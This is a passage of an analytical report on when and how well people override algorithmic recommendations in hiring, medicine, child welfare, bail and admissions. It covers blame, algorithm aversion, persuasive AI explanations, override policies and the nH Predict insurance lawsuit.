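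A screener would be pursuing a different goal if she agreed that a Black child and a white child were in equal danger but dismissed the Black child's report to even up the totals. None of the people Cheng and colleagues quote described doing this. Even someone who approved of the goal should hesitate to leave it to individual screeners, who see one report at a time and can't tell how large the gap is. A screener might correct for a problem that the designers had already fixed, or that her supervisor was about to correct for too.

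## Why override rates and results differ between settings

Doctors dismiss most of the drug alerts they see, while bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city reject fewer than one recommendation in five. Reviewers considered most of the doctors' overrides sound, but the judges' overrides raised misconduct. The table lists differences between the four settings that might explain such results. It covers one well-studied kind of tool per setting: the job test in Hoffman and colleagues' study, hospital drug alerts, Allegheny County's screening tool and the mid-Atlantic bail tool.

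| | Hiring | Medicine | Child welfare | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 22% | 46–96% | 34% | 18% |
| What the rate counts | Exceptions, out of the most a manager could have made | Alerts dismissed, out of alerts shown | Reports dismissed, out of reports flagged for investigation | Decisions against the tool, out of all hearings |
| What the person sees that the tool does not | The applicant in person | The patient, and facts missing from the record | The caller's account | Address, telephone number, officers' notes |
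| How often the tool is wrong | No figure | 36–93% of alerts false or irrelevant, depending on the study | No figure | About 14% of people recommended for release would fail; no figure for detention |
| How soon the person learns the outcome | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure; never for people in jail |
| Who gets the blame for errors | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | The judge, by assumption |
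| Did overrides help? | No; managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner | Mostly justified, but almost never for the most dangerous alerts | Yes when the score was wrongly low; otherwise unclear | No; misconduct rose by 2.4 points |

The rates in the first row cannot be ranked against each other because each has a different denominator. The rows on feedback and blame are nearly empty because the studies behind the table measured neither.

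Even a complete table could not show which difference matters, because the four settings differ in at least five ways and almost any explanation would fit. Doctors, for example, have the highest override rate, but they also have the least reliable tool and can examine the patient, and either could be the reason.

Comparisons within one setting are more informative than comparisons between settings. In the Boston intensive care units, staff overrode 2 per cent of old-age alerts, which were usually worth acting on, and 97 per cent of kidney alerts, many of which were not. That gap is wider than the gap between any two settings in the table. The two kinds of alert differ in other ways, but the doctors' training or temperament can't explain the gap.

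The choice of threshold also changes the override rate. In June 2011 the Kentucky legislature began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Albright reports that these defendants made up 90 per cent of cases, although judges had been setting bail without money in only 32 per cent. The state's tool scored people from 0 to 24, and the recommendation covered scores below 14. A threshold of 4 would have matched the judges' existing rate. Judges became more lenient after the change, but they still rejected roughly half of the new recommendations. With the lower threshold, the same judges using the same tool would have had far fewer recommendations to reject.

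### Fear of blame

Kentucky's law also created a good test of what a recommendation adds to a score. Before June 2011, a court officer phoned a judge within a day of the arrest, described the case and might mention whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The judge then decided in a few minutes. After June 2011, the officer had to mention the risk level, and the call included the recommendation if the risk was low or moderate. A judge could override it by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so they can serve as a comparison group.

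After the law, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent, among low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. Because the tool calculated risk the same way before and after the law, this suggests that the recommendations did more than inform judges about risk.

Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the threshold, who posed nearly the same risk. After the law, defendants who scored 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail than those who scored 14. Some of that gap came from the label changing from "high" to "moderate", and some from a difference in felony records at that point on the scale. Both factors were present before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. The gap therefore grew by 6.2 percentage points, about 40 per cent of the 16 per cent rate for defendants who scored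 14.

That figure is slightly too high, because some judges were hearing the risk level for the first time. To estimate how often this happened, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The results suggest that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. By a rough calculation, if they had used the levels in every case, the earlier jump would have been about 8.1 points instead of 6.5. That would put the recommendation's effect at 4.6 points, or nearly 30 per cent of the base rate. Albright's own range is 30 to 40 per cent.

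Another check looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a tool to see that these people are low-risk, but lenient bail rose by about 15 points for them too.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge. In the model, she sets lenient bail when

p × m < q × d

where p is the chance that the defendant fails if released without money bail, m is what a visible failure costs her reputation, q is the chance that money bail keeps him in jail, and d is what jailing him costs her. Suppose p is 20 per cent, q is 50 per cent, m is 3 and d is 1. Lenient bail has an expected cost of 0.6 and money bail 0.5, so she sets money bail. If a recommendation to release lets her share the blame and m falls to 2, lenient bail costs only 0.4 and she chooses that. Her estimate of the risk has not changed.

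Some anecdotes fit this account. In New York, some judges routinely told the court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a prosecutor faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

The Kentucky study shows that the recommendation caused judges to be more lenient, but the data do not measure blame, so the reason for the effect is an inference. Because the recommendation is written into law, judges can also see from it what the legislature wants, and they have to give a reason to override it, which takes a little effort. Either of these could have made them more lenient even if none of them feared criticism. In a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright more cautiously attributes the effect to a change in "the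 cost of certain decisions", which would cover all three explanations.

Two other studies that Albright cites also suggest that recommendations affect decisions, but they don't support the explanation. Bushway, Owens and Piehl found that when officials miscalculated a sentencing guideline, the mistaken recommendation changed the sentence. Hausman found that release rates at the US immigration enforcement agency fell by half after the agency removed recommendations to release, although its risk predictions changed at the same time.

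Elections provide more direct evidence of how blame affects overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. The judges' skill and the tool are unlikely to have changed so briefly, so public scrutiny is the natural explanation. Although judges overrode the tool less often before elections, misconduct before trial hardly changed.

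Scrutiny might also explain why mid-Atlantic judges became stricter for a few shifts after hearing a shocking violent case. The researchers called this an overreaction, meaning that the judges misjudged the risk. Albright suggests that such a case may instead make leniency riskier for the judge personally. In that case, the judge estimates the next defendant's risk correctly but jails him anyway to protect herself. Both explanations predict the same decisions, so a supervisor would need to ask for the judge's risk estimate separately to tell them apart.

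### Seeing a tool fail

People may also override a tool because they have watched it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including wrong ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

The same three researchers found a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). People were considerably more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and this improved their own forecasts. How much they could adjust the model's forecasts made little difference, so they seem to have wanted some control rather than a lot of it. Letting experts override a tool may therefore make them use it more, an effect that can't be measured by counting good and bad overrides.

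Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that lay people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

These results are compatible because Logg and colleagues mostly studied people who had not seen the algorithm fail, while Dietvorst and colleagues showed people its errors. Both sets of experiments predict that managers, doctors and judges will resist algorithmic recommendations, because they have opinions of their own, are used to making such judgements, and see some of the tool's failures.

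Experts see only some of an algorithm's errors, because some outcomes are never observed (the missing-outcome problem). A bail judge finds out when someone released on the tool's advice is arrested again, but never finds out that someone jailed on its advice would have been harmless. If judges override the tool because of the errors they see, they would mostly override it to be stricter. Fear of blame would have the same effect.

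Whether the mid-Atlantic judges behaved this way depends on how we count money bail. If we count defendants who pay bail as released, the judges rejected recommendations to detain far more often than recommendations to release, which is the opposite of the prediction. If we count any money bail as the harsher decision, the pattern reverses and fits the prediction well. The second count may be closer to how judges see bail, though nobody has tested this directly. A judge who set bail at $5,000 can say she tried to hold the defendant, even if his family paid the next morning.

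Experiments with chatbots show that aversion to algorithms is far from universal. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong. With the AI available, people almost stopped saying that they didn't know. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, but were nearly twice as confident.

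When Marcoccia and colleagues paid for right answers and penalised wrong ones, people followed the AI less and did better. They were still much less likely to decline to answer than people without the AI. So stakes affect deference even when the person, the task and the tool stay the same. The experiments don't show how much deference would be sensible in ordinary use, because the AI's advice was wrong by design.

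People do not always override the recommendations that most need correcting. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

### A different score for the same applicant

Blame and aversion can explain overrides only if people pay attention to the tool. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in a college admissions field experiment that changed only the score. The experiment took place at a highly selective American university that received 19,545 applications in the 2022 regular round. The researchers built two models of about equal accuracy to predict who would be admitted, one trained on a single earlier year of applications and the other on two. Each model gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10, and a coin toss decided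 which of the two scores the admissions officers saw.

This design avoids the ethical problem of showing officers scores that researchers know to be wrong, because both scores were defensible. The models gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants, and those scores were about two places apart on average.

Officers admitted about 4.4 per cent of these applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0 per cent when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points has a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which score they saw.

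That conclusion is a little too strong. The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point, but officers admit only 4 per cent of applicants, so even one extra point would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter.

The paper's breakdown by the size of the disagreement also seems to contain an error. Among applicants whom the first model rated higher, the listed effects have the opposite sign from the differences between the admission rates beside them. Correcting the signs changes the pattern but not the overall estimate. Where the scores differed by at least two places, officers admitted about 4.2 per cent of applicants when they saw the higher score and 3.1 per cent when they saw the lower. The standard error of that difference is about 0.4 percentage points, so chance would seldom produce it. Where the scores differed by only one place, there was no apparent effect.

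This recalculation is suggestive at best. The split at two places was not planned in advance, and among the 462 applicants whose scores differed by exactly five, those whose higher score was displayed did worse. But officers who ignore trivial differences and respond to larger ones would produce roughly this pattern, which could not be seen in the original breakdown.

If the true effect is zero, that could mean officers ignore the score or that they use it while allowing for its imprecision. The strong link between scores and admissions doesn't show which, because the models were trained to reproduce the university's past decisions, and their scores would predict new ones even if nobody looked at the scores.

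The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and no score triggered a recommendation. Officers also read letters from teachers and counsellors that the models never received. Kentucky's judges got an explicit recommendation and responded more than the admissions officers did. The comparison can't show that the recommendation caused this difference, because the two groups also differ in workload, information and what the public expects of them. Albright's evidence that recommendations matter is stronger because it comes from one court system.

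### Explanations that persuade

Many newer tools give a written rationale with their recommendation. The rationale could help an expert spot a bad recommendation, or it could lead her to abandon a good override. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals and make 3,002 decisions in total. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

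Evaluators with AI were 19 per cent more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Written rationales increased agreement but did not produce better decisions than the recommendation alone. A 2026 version of the study, quoted in Wright (2026), *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, found that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale. It also introduced the term *productive override* for correctly rejecting a wrong recommendation, and concluded that rationales suppressed such overrides because people read the rationales instead of checking the proposal.

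Both versions found that the rationale added nothing useful. The 2025 version found that evaluators who saw a rationale still did better than evaluators working alone, but the other version did not find this.

Some of the harm may come from evaluators simply becoming stricter. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the study, reports that evaluators who saw rationales for rejection advanced fewer bad proposals but also turned down more good ones, as stricter evaluators would. Whether this is a loss depends on how much worse it is to miss a good idea than to waste time on a bad one. The study measured quality by four experts' opinions, so nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded.

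Okoone reports that evaluators screening unfamiliar inventions agreed with the AI roughly 75 per cent of the time in both AI groups, compared with 54 per cent among evaluators working alone. The Dane County judge, who was deciding on bail, also agreed with the tool in about 75 per cent of cases, but would have agreed in nearly 70 per cent without seeing it. The override rate was therefore about 25 per cent in both settings, but the AI raised agreement by about 21 points among the evaluators and the tool raised it by under 6 for the judge. The evaluators may have had weaker views to begin with.

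#### Doctors and lay people

Expertise seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from lay participants to primary care doctors, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was wrong, its diagnosis alone cut lay people's accuracy by 14.6 per cent, and adding a written explanation increased the loss to 21.1 per cent. When the AI was right, the explanation helped them more than the diagnosis alone did. The explanations made lay people follow the AI more but did not help them judge when it was right.

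The doctors were much harder to mislead. The AI improved their accuracy by 25.8 per cent without an explanation and 17.7 per cent with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations did make the doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

Because the researchers controlled who saw the explanations, the effect of the explanations is causal. The difference between doctors and lay people can't be attributed to expertise alone, since the two groups differ in much more than medical training. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about applying results from online volunteers to clinicians, and about assuming that people without relevant expertise will resist a fluent tool as doctors do.

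Persuasive explanations do not always change the quality of decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment that varied how persuasive the explanations were. People were about as accurate with the explanations as with the prediction alone. Exploratory analyses suggested that more persuasive text slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

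#### Explanations that lead to more overrides

The content of an explanation may affect override rates more than its clarity. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and received an AI's predictions of who would default. When an explanation showed that the AI had marked down non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. They objected to how the AI had reached its prediction and had not found a mistake in it, so these overrides reflect a goal other than maximising profit.

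Participants whose bonus depended on repayment still asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations, apparently because they preferred not to know. They avoided the explanations less when these were purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden. Staff who are paid for results might therefore rarely override recommendations on grounds of fairness, even if they care about it. In a second experiment, Chan found that people also undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate by adding to what they already knew.

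### Who is better alone

Whether overrides help may depend less on the setting than on whether the person or the tool is the better judge alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone, and people did with AI's help. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and results were better when people used AI to create something, such as a piece of writing.

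People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone where people were the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

The results of overrides broadly depend on whether the expert knows more than the algorithm. Doctors know more than drug-alert software, and most of their overrides were justified. The job test and the bail tool ranked people better than most managers and judges did, and overriding them made results worse. Most radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were less accurate than the AI, and seeing its predictions did not help them on average.

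But this match is partly circular, because the same evidence shows both that the bail tool ranks defendants better than judges do and that judges' overrides do harm. To use the pattern as an explanation, a court would need to know whether the judges or the tool performed better before it let judges see the tool. The half of Dane County cases without a printout allows that comparison.

The pooled comparison also can't establish that relative skill caused the difference, because it wasn't an experiment. Tasks in which people beat AI differ from other tasks in many ways, any of which could explain why combining the two worked. The studies date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved the kind of language model that now writes explanations, and AI has since improved relative to people. If the pattern holds, more people's overrides will make results worse.

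### What only the comparison supports

Each causal finding comes from varying one factor within one setting. An explicit recommendation changed bail decisions in Kentucky, elections changed how often judges followed advice to detain, and written rationales changed which proposals evaluators rejected. These findings don't show how much each factor contributes to the differences between settings in the table, such as the gap between hospitals and courts.

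One popular explanation is that overrides work where people have good private information. Most of the support for it comes from comparing the settings. Child-welfare screeners, who hear a new allegation in every case, appear to make better overrides than mid-Atlantic judges, who often decide from a short report before the hearing starts. But hiring managers could meet applicants in person and still did badly. The closest thing to a direct test is the X-ray experiment, in which the patient's history made radiologists slightly more accurate but did not change how much the AI helped them. More information does not seem to be enough if people combine it badly.

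The other explanation is that experts get different amounts of feedback. Hiring managers, bail judges and child-welfare screeners don't see many of the outcomes of their decisions, whereas a doctor can at least see when a patient reacts badly to a drug. Doctors might therefore learn better than the others when to override, but none of these studies varied how much feedback people received.

Experience provides an indirect test of whether feedback matters, since people who learn from outcomes should improve over the years. The more experienced judges in the mid-Atlantic city did not do detectably better with the tool than their colleagues, and neither did the more experienced radiologists. Their work may give them too little usable feedback to learn from. But more feedback might not improve their decisions much, in which case slow feedback does not explain why some people override well and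 others badly.

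## Setting and auditing an override policy

An organisation has to decide how freely its staff may override a tool, even if it can't tell why some of them do it well and others badly. Policies range from treating the tool's output as advice to treating it as the decision, which people can appeal afterwards. Tighter rules prevent more bad overrides but also more good ones, so the choice depends on how many of each the staff make, and on how much harm comes from allowing a bad override or blocking a good one.

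### From advice to automatic decisions

The Colorado child-welfare teams could disregard the score or never look it up. Treating a tool as advice suits work in which staff regularly have important information that the tool lacks, such as the allegation in a new report of abuse. It also suits a tool that nobody has tested on local cases. The drawback is that people who judge badly can go on rejecting good advice, as most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges did. Staff may also stop opening the tool, and then it won't affect their decisions.

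An agency can instead make the recommendation the default and ask anyone who rejects it for a reason. This is suitable when the tool is reasonably accurate and the agency wants to shift borderline decisions without blocking exceptions. Judges in Kentucky became more lenient under such a rule, though they still rejected about half of the recommendations. Reasons take time to write, and they lose their value once people learn which phrases are accepted. For example, a doctor may pick "will monitor" from a menu without planning to order a test.

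Requiring a supervisor's approval takes more staff time, because two people must look at the case. It makes sense when a bad override could be disastrous and the supervisor has time to check the facts herself. Allegheny County requires approval before a screener can dismiss a report that the tool has flagged, and staff still dismiss about a third of those reports. But approval doesn't guarantee better overrides. Federal probation officers in the United States need it to change someone's level of supervision, yet the people they moved to a higher level were rearrested about as often as others at the original level. Supervisors may take a colleague's word or share her fear of blame. Requiring approval in only one direction also biases decisions toward the choice that doesn't need it. An Allegheny County screener who is unsure about a flagged report can investigate it without asking anyone,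 so she may do so to avoid the conversation with her supervisor.

Some exceptions are easy to describe in advance, such as a file that lists another man's conviction or a patient who has already taken the drug without harm. These resemble Meehl's broken leg, and where they account for most good overrides, an agency can allow overrides on listed grounds only. But staff who meet an unforeseen exception must then either follow a bad recommendation or stretch a listed ground to fit. A listed ground can also be wrong, so an agency should test each one separately.

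A stricter option is to let only people with a good record override the tool. This is appealing because about one bail judge in ten did better than the tool, but those judges are hard to identify.

The strictest policy makes the tool's recommendation binding but allows appeals. The evidence favours it where overrides are nearly always wrong or where the tool's mistakes do little harm. At the hospital Edrees and colleagues studied, reviewers approved of only one in 193 overrides of the most severe drug alerts. That hospital could block these orders and let doctors phone a pharmacist to lift the block. Automatically interviewing the software engineers a tool selects is low-risk, since a mistake wastes only an interviewer's time.

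An appeals process poorly protects people who are ill or don't know how to appeal. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 19 companies that run private Medicare plans for older Americans. In June 2024 they denied 12 per cent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the appealed denials.

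Out of 100 denials, then, about 17 patients won on appeal and 82 never appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 82 would have won less often. But even if only half would have won, 41 patients went without care they were entitled to, more than twice as many as the appeals helped. The inspector general didn't examine whether a tool had played any part in the denials, but the figures show that appeals can leave most wrong denials uncorrected, whether a person or a tool makes the first decision.

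### Who should keep their discretion

In this invented example, a court has 100 judges who each release 100 people a year. If the tool chose whom to release, 14 per cent of those released would miss a hearing or be arrested again. Twenty of the judges do better than the tool, with a rate of 12 per cent, and the other 80 do worse, with 17 per cent.

| Policy | Judges who may override | Failures per 10,000 people released |
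|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | All 100 | 1,600 |
| No discretion | None | 1,400 |
| Selective, if the court knew who was better | The 20 better judges | 1,360 |
| Selective, based on 100 cases each | 14 better, 16 weaker | 1,420 |
| Selective, based on 400 cases each | 17 better, 3 weaker | 1,375 |
| Selective with a stricter test, 100 cases each | 7 better, 3 weaker | 1,395 |

Taking away everyone's discretion prevents 200 failures, and giving it back to the 20 better judges would prevent 40 more. Even with perfect knowledge of which judges are better, most of the gain comes from stopping the weaker ones from overriding.

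The court can only estimate each judge's failure rate from past cases, and with 100 cases the estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A judge whose true rate is 12 per cent will look worse than the tool more than a quarter of the time, and one whose true rate is 17 per cent will look better than the tool about a fifth of the time. If the court trusts every judge who looks better than the tool, it trusts 14 of the 20 better judges and 16 of the 80 weaker ones. More than half of the trusted judges are worse than the tool, and the court would have done better to trust none of the 100.

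Quadrupling the number of cases halves the standard error and recovers most of the possible gain. Alternatively, the court could give discretion only to judges who appear at least 3.5 points better than the tool. This rule excludes nearly all the weaker judges but also most of the better ones, so the result is hardly different from allowing no discretion.

Real courts would have a harder time than the court in this example. Some of the mid-Atlantic judges had only about 100 cases. The example also assumes that the court knows the tool's failure rate exactly, which is impossible when outcomes are missing. And a judge who loses her discretion can no longer override the tool, so she has no way to earn that discretion back.

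An agency will often learn more by restricting certain kinds of override than by restricting individual decision-makers. If each of a court's 100 judges detains 20 people with low risk scores in a year because they live out of state, the court has 2,000 such decisions to examine, but only 20 for each judge. Rambachan's results for bail judges are consistent with this.

The calculation counts only failures, so it leaves out any other legitimate goal that the judges' overrides serve.

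### Designing advice around the people who use it

Restricting staff is not the only way to get better decisions from them, because an agency can also change what the tool recommends. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, point out that designers usually train a tool to be right as often as possible, as if everyone would follow it. But a recommendation that people ignore has no effect, so its accuracy doesn't matter. What matters is

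total mistakes = mistakes in the recommendations people follow + mistakes in the decisions people make for themselves

Suppose ten applicants get the same result on a personality test. Six are engineers, who all turn out well, and four applied for jobs in communications, where only one turns out well. The tool sees the test result but not the job. Seven of the ten are good, so the most accurate recommendation is to hire them all. But the manager knows that engineers turn out well and hires them whatever the tool recommends. The advice therefore affects only the other four, and for three of those it is wrong. "Don't hire" would be better advice, even though it is wrong about seven of the ten applicants. (These numbers are also invented.)

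McLaughlin and Spiess tested this idea online with 1,083 people, who each made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, and the algorithms had data on the applicant's personality type. All the applicants for engineering jobs were good, as were 60 per cent of those for sales and 40 per cent of those for communications. Someone who made the best use of either the job or the personality type alone would have been right 76 per cent of the time. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive either no advice or advice from one of four algorithms.

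| Advice | Correct decisions | Recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | n/a |
| Predictive: most accurate if followed every time | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary: most accurate for applicants who aren't engineers | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Triage: predictive, but silent where the person's own knowledge is a better guide | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary triage: both changes | 80.1% | 28.2% |

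People did best with the complementary algorithm, even though they rejected its advice more often than the predictive algorithm's. If they had followed every recommendation, the complementary algorithm could not have beaten the predictive one. A manager who chose the algorithm with fewer overrides would have picked the wrong one.

The combined design should have performed best, since a perfectly rational person using it would have made only one mistake in 25. It did slightly worse than the simpler complementary design, though the difference could be due to chance. Complexity seems to make a design harder to use well. Of the 961 participants who received advice, 376 got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and the benefits of the better designs were clear only among participants who understood their algorithm.

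Designing the advice was much easier in the experiment than it would be at a real company, because the researchers knew exactly what participants knew and could guess when they would reject the advice. For an employer who doesn't know this, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest collecting decisions that managers made without a tool, finding the kinds of applicant they tend to misjudge, and giving advice about those. This assumes that people are more willing to take advice in the cases they would get wrong. An employer should check that assumption first, because the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave too little weight to the AI even when it was confident and right.

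In the simplest version of this approach, a court could show the recommendation only in the kinds of cases where it improves decisions. In Dane County, the best simple rule of this sort would barely have reduced the judge's errors, so a county shouldn't expect much from such a rule when the tool is weak. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Noti and Chen's finding that people rely more on advice when the tool sometimes withholds it.

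An agency can also ask for the person's own judgement before it shows the score. This makes it harder for the person to drift towards the score without noticing, and it produces the unaided decisions that a complementary design needs. The agency could then let a formula combine the judgement and the score, since people may combine them as badly as the radiologists did. But asking for a judgement first makes every case take longer, and people may defend their first opinion once it is on file.

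Feedback on past overrides is easy to give, but its effect depends on its content. At Penda Health, comparing clinicians with their peers seems to have helped because most of the red warnings were sound. With a poor tool, the same feedback would teach people to follow bad advice. Telling them how the patients or defendants fared after an override would be safer, though this is untested.

### Ceilings and the right to override

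Some American prison and juvenile-detention systems cap the override rate, often at between 5 and 20 per cent. A cap stops staff from abandoning a tool altogether. In juvenile detention, a separate cap on stricter overrides can also keep young people from being locked up when the tool recommends release.

A ceiling on overrides is a poor test of their quality. The federal probation officers would have stayed within a 15 per cent limit, although their overrides made the risk levels less accurate. Most overrides by intensive care staff in Boston were sound, but there were too many to meet any such limit. A hard limit also treats cases differently depending on the date. If an office reaches its limit in November, staff may be unable to correct the score of a child who arrives in December with an obvious error in her file. A ceiling does less harm if exceeding it leads to a review of the tool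 and the overrides instead of a ban on further overrides.

European law addresses the opposite risk, that people will be unable to reject a tool's output. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can choose not to use them, can disregard, override or reverse their output, and are helped to stay aware of automation bias. These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one covers AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

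A right to override is a minimum, but it doesn't ensure that people will use it well. The participants in Wilson and colleagues' study could reject every biased recommendation, but they mostly reproduced the bias. An employer could also install software that allows overrides and then discipline people for making them.

### Pressure to follow the tool: nH Predict

A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth raises the possibility that staff's right to override an algorithm existed only on paper. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay and uses a tool called nH Predict. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, explains that the tool compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

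#### What each side claims

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off payment for care, although its plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs also argue that everyone in the class overpaid for insurance, because their premiums were supposed to pay for the promised review.

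UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict decides anything. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a support tool that helps staff and patients plan future care. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but can't deny it. If a coordinator is unsure whether a patient qualifies, one of about 122 physicians reviews the case and decides.

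Requiring a doctor for the harsher decision is sensible, but whether it protects patients depends on what happens to employees who disagree with the tool. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the tool projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, a projection of 20 days would leave less than five hours of leeway. If it applied to an average, a coordinator could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. Either way, a low override rate would not show whether staff agreed with the tool. These claims come from a press report, and no court has ruled on them.

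The claim that nH Predict has a "90 per cent error rate" is also an allegation, and it is misleading. The complaint bases it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, but also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Together, those figures would show that 0.18 per cent of denials were wrong and 0.02 per cent were right. The other 99.8 per cent were not tested on appeal, so the true error rate could be almost anything.

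#### What investigators and judges have found

A US Senate subcommittee's staff reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is stronger evidence than the appeals figure, but it can't isolate the tool's effect, because new people took over the reviews at the same time. HHS OIG found that naviHealth denied 14 per cent of requests for admission to a nursing facility, compared with 11 per cent where insurers handled requests themselves, and that insurers reversed 97 per cent of naviHealth's denials on appeal. The OIG report doesn't mention nH Predict, and it concerns patients who were refused admission, while Lokken's coverage ended during his stay.

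The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has not decided whether the tool made coverage decisions. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the families pursue claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract and its duty of good faith. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge in March, leaves the tool's role to be decided later in the case.

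That order is still useful to anyone designing an audit, because the judge had to decide which records could show how much freedom the staff had. She ordered UnitedHealth to produce evaluations, pay and disciplinary records, going back to November 2017, for the coordinators and physicians who make recommendations about this care. She also ordered documents on whether the company designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions, and on how its internal AI Review Board supervised it. She did not require the source code or the data. UnitedHealth had objected that naming everyone involved in denials would mean listing thousands of employees. According to *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the judge limited the list to those who had handled the denials of 300 members.

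The case is far from a verdict. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and expected it to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. On 1 September Elkins (2026), in *Scheduling Order*, let UnitedHealth amend its defence and asked both sides to propose new dates for other deadlines, so the timetable may slip. UnitedHealth Group denied any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026), filed three days later. In October 2026 Georgetown Law's list of filings showed another scheduling order, dated 18 September, but no ruling on the class or on who is right.

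### Auditing the policy

An audit should begin with a random sample of all decisions, including those in which staff followed the tool. Automation bias and pressure to comply both lead staff to agree with the tool, so an auditor who reads only overrides will miss them. The auditor should then add every override of the most dangerous kind, because a random sample may contain none. When the auditor combines the two groups, each must be weighted by its actual share of all cases.

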